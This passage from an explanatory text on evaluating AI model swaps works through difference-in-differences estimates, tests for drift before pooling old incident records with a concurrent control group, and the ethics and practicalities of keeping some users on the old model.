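### Difference-in-differences

Sometimes a developer switches one country or product to a new model first for practical reasons, and the groups differ from the start. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's incident rate changed. Suppose a developer switches region A to the new model and leaves region B on the old one. Rates are incidents per 100,000 turns.

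| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (switches to the new model) | 19 | 37 | +18 |
| Region B (keeps the old model) | 15 | 25 | +10 |

The estimated effect of the swap is 18 − 10 = 8 incidents per 100,000 turns. Without the swap, region A's rate would have been 19 + 10 = 29.

This comparison assumes parallel trends: without the swap, both regions' rates would have changed by the same amount. The regions can have different rates, but nothing other than the swap can change the difference between them. The assumption fails if launch publicity brings in new users only in region A, or if schools are on holiday in only one region.

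It also depends on the scale. Region B's rate rose by a factor of 1.67. If region A's rate would have risen by the same factor without the swap, it would have reached 31.7, and the effect of the swap is 5.3 instead of 8. A developer should choose the scale in advance and report both results if they differ much.

The assumption is more credible if the two regions' rates moved together for half a year before the swap, though the launch could still have affected them differently. The method also needs a lot of data because it combines the chance errors of four rates. With 200,000 turns in each cell of the table, the standard error is about 7 per 100,000, almost as large as the estimated effect. With 2 million turns in each, it is about 2.

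### Testing old records before pooling them

A small concurrent group contains few incidents, while the old model's records may contain many. Pocock proposed pooling the two. Before doing so, the developer should check whether the old rate still applies.

Suppose the old records contain 190 incidents in 1 million turns, or 19 per 100,000. After the swap, users who stayed on the old model have 40 incidents in 200,000 turns, or 20 per 100,000. The rate ratio is 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.48, so the data show no clear drift. Pooling the old records with the concurrent group gives 230 incidents in 1.2 million turns, or 19.2 per 100,000, and reduces the standard error from about 16% of the rate for the concurrent group alone to about 7%.

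If the concurrent group had instead produced 60 incidents, its rate would be 30 per 100,000 and the ratio 1.58, with an interval from 1.18 to 2.11. This would mean the old model's rate had risen, so its old records would no longer reflect how it behaves now. The developer would need to use the concurrent group alone, or adjust the old records for changes in traffic and test them again.

This procedure often misses drift when the concurrent group is small. If the old model's true rate had risen by 25%, a test at the 5% level on samples of this size would detect the rise only about 28% of the time. If the test missed the rise, pooling would underestimate the old rate by about 17% and make the new model look worse than it is. Testing at the 20% level instead raises the chance of detection to just over half.

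A stricter rule is to pool only if the whole interval lies within a margin chosen in advance, such as a change of 25% in either direction. The first example would fail because its interval reaches 1.48. A developer could also give the old records partial weight, using the Bayesian methods described earlier.

### Objections to holding users back

Leaving people on the old model is unethical when the new one fixes a known and serious failure. More often, the developer doesn't know which model is safer overall, because most releases improve some categories and worsen others.

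Keeping a small control group on the old model can also prevent more incidents than it causes. Suppose the service handles 10 million turns a month and the models differ by 18 incidents per 100,000 turns. If the new model is safer, keeping 1% of users on the old one causes about 18 extra incidents a month. If the new model is worse and everyone has it, each month that the problem goes unnoticed causes about 1,800 extra incidents. This comparison assumes that incidents are similarly severe and that the control group would reveal the problem sooner. A developer can reduce the risk further by sending sensitive conversations in both groups to whichever model handles them better, but then it can't compare the two models on those conversations.

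Cost is a weaker objection to a concurrent group when the study is short. The old model is already in service when the new one replaces it, and keeping it running for a few more weeks costs less than setting it up again later.

Interference between users is harder to deal with. People in the control group may use a colleague's account, and a trick for getting around the new model's rules may spread online to users of the old one. Both would make the models look more alike than they are. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomization to fit the way participants affect each other, and checking whether they use the system they were assigned. For a workplace assistant, that could mean assigning each company to one model. The study would then need more turns, because colleagues' results are related, and tricks could still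 spread online between companies.

A small concurrent group can't reliably measure the rarest incidents. A 1% group on this service would produce about 19 incidents a month at a rate of 19 per 100,000 turns, enough to reliably detect a ratio of about 1.9, but only about one a month at a rate of 1 per 100,000. For incidents this rare, the developer has to rely on old records or on replaying new traffic through the old model, and can use the concurrent group to test both methods on more common incidents. If replay accurately predicts the control group's rates of harassment and hate, the developer has some reason to trust its estimate for a rarer kind of disallowed content, but much less reason to trust its estimate of how often an agent deletes files.
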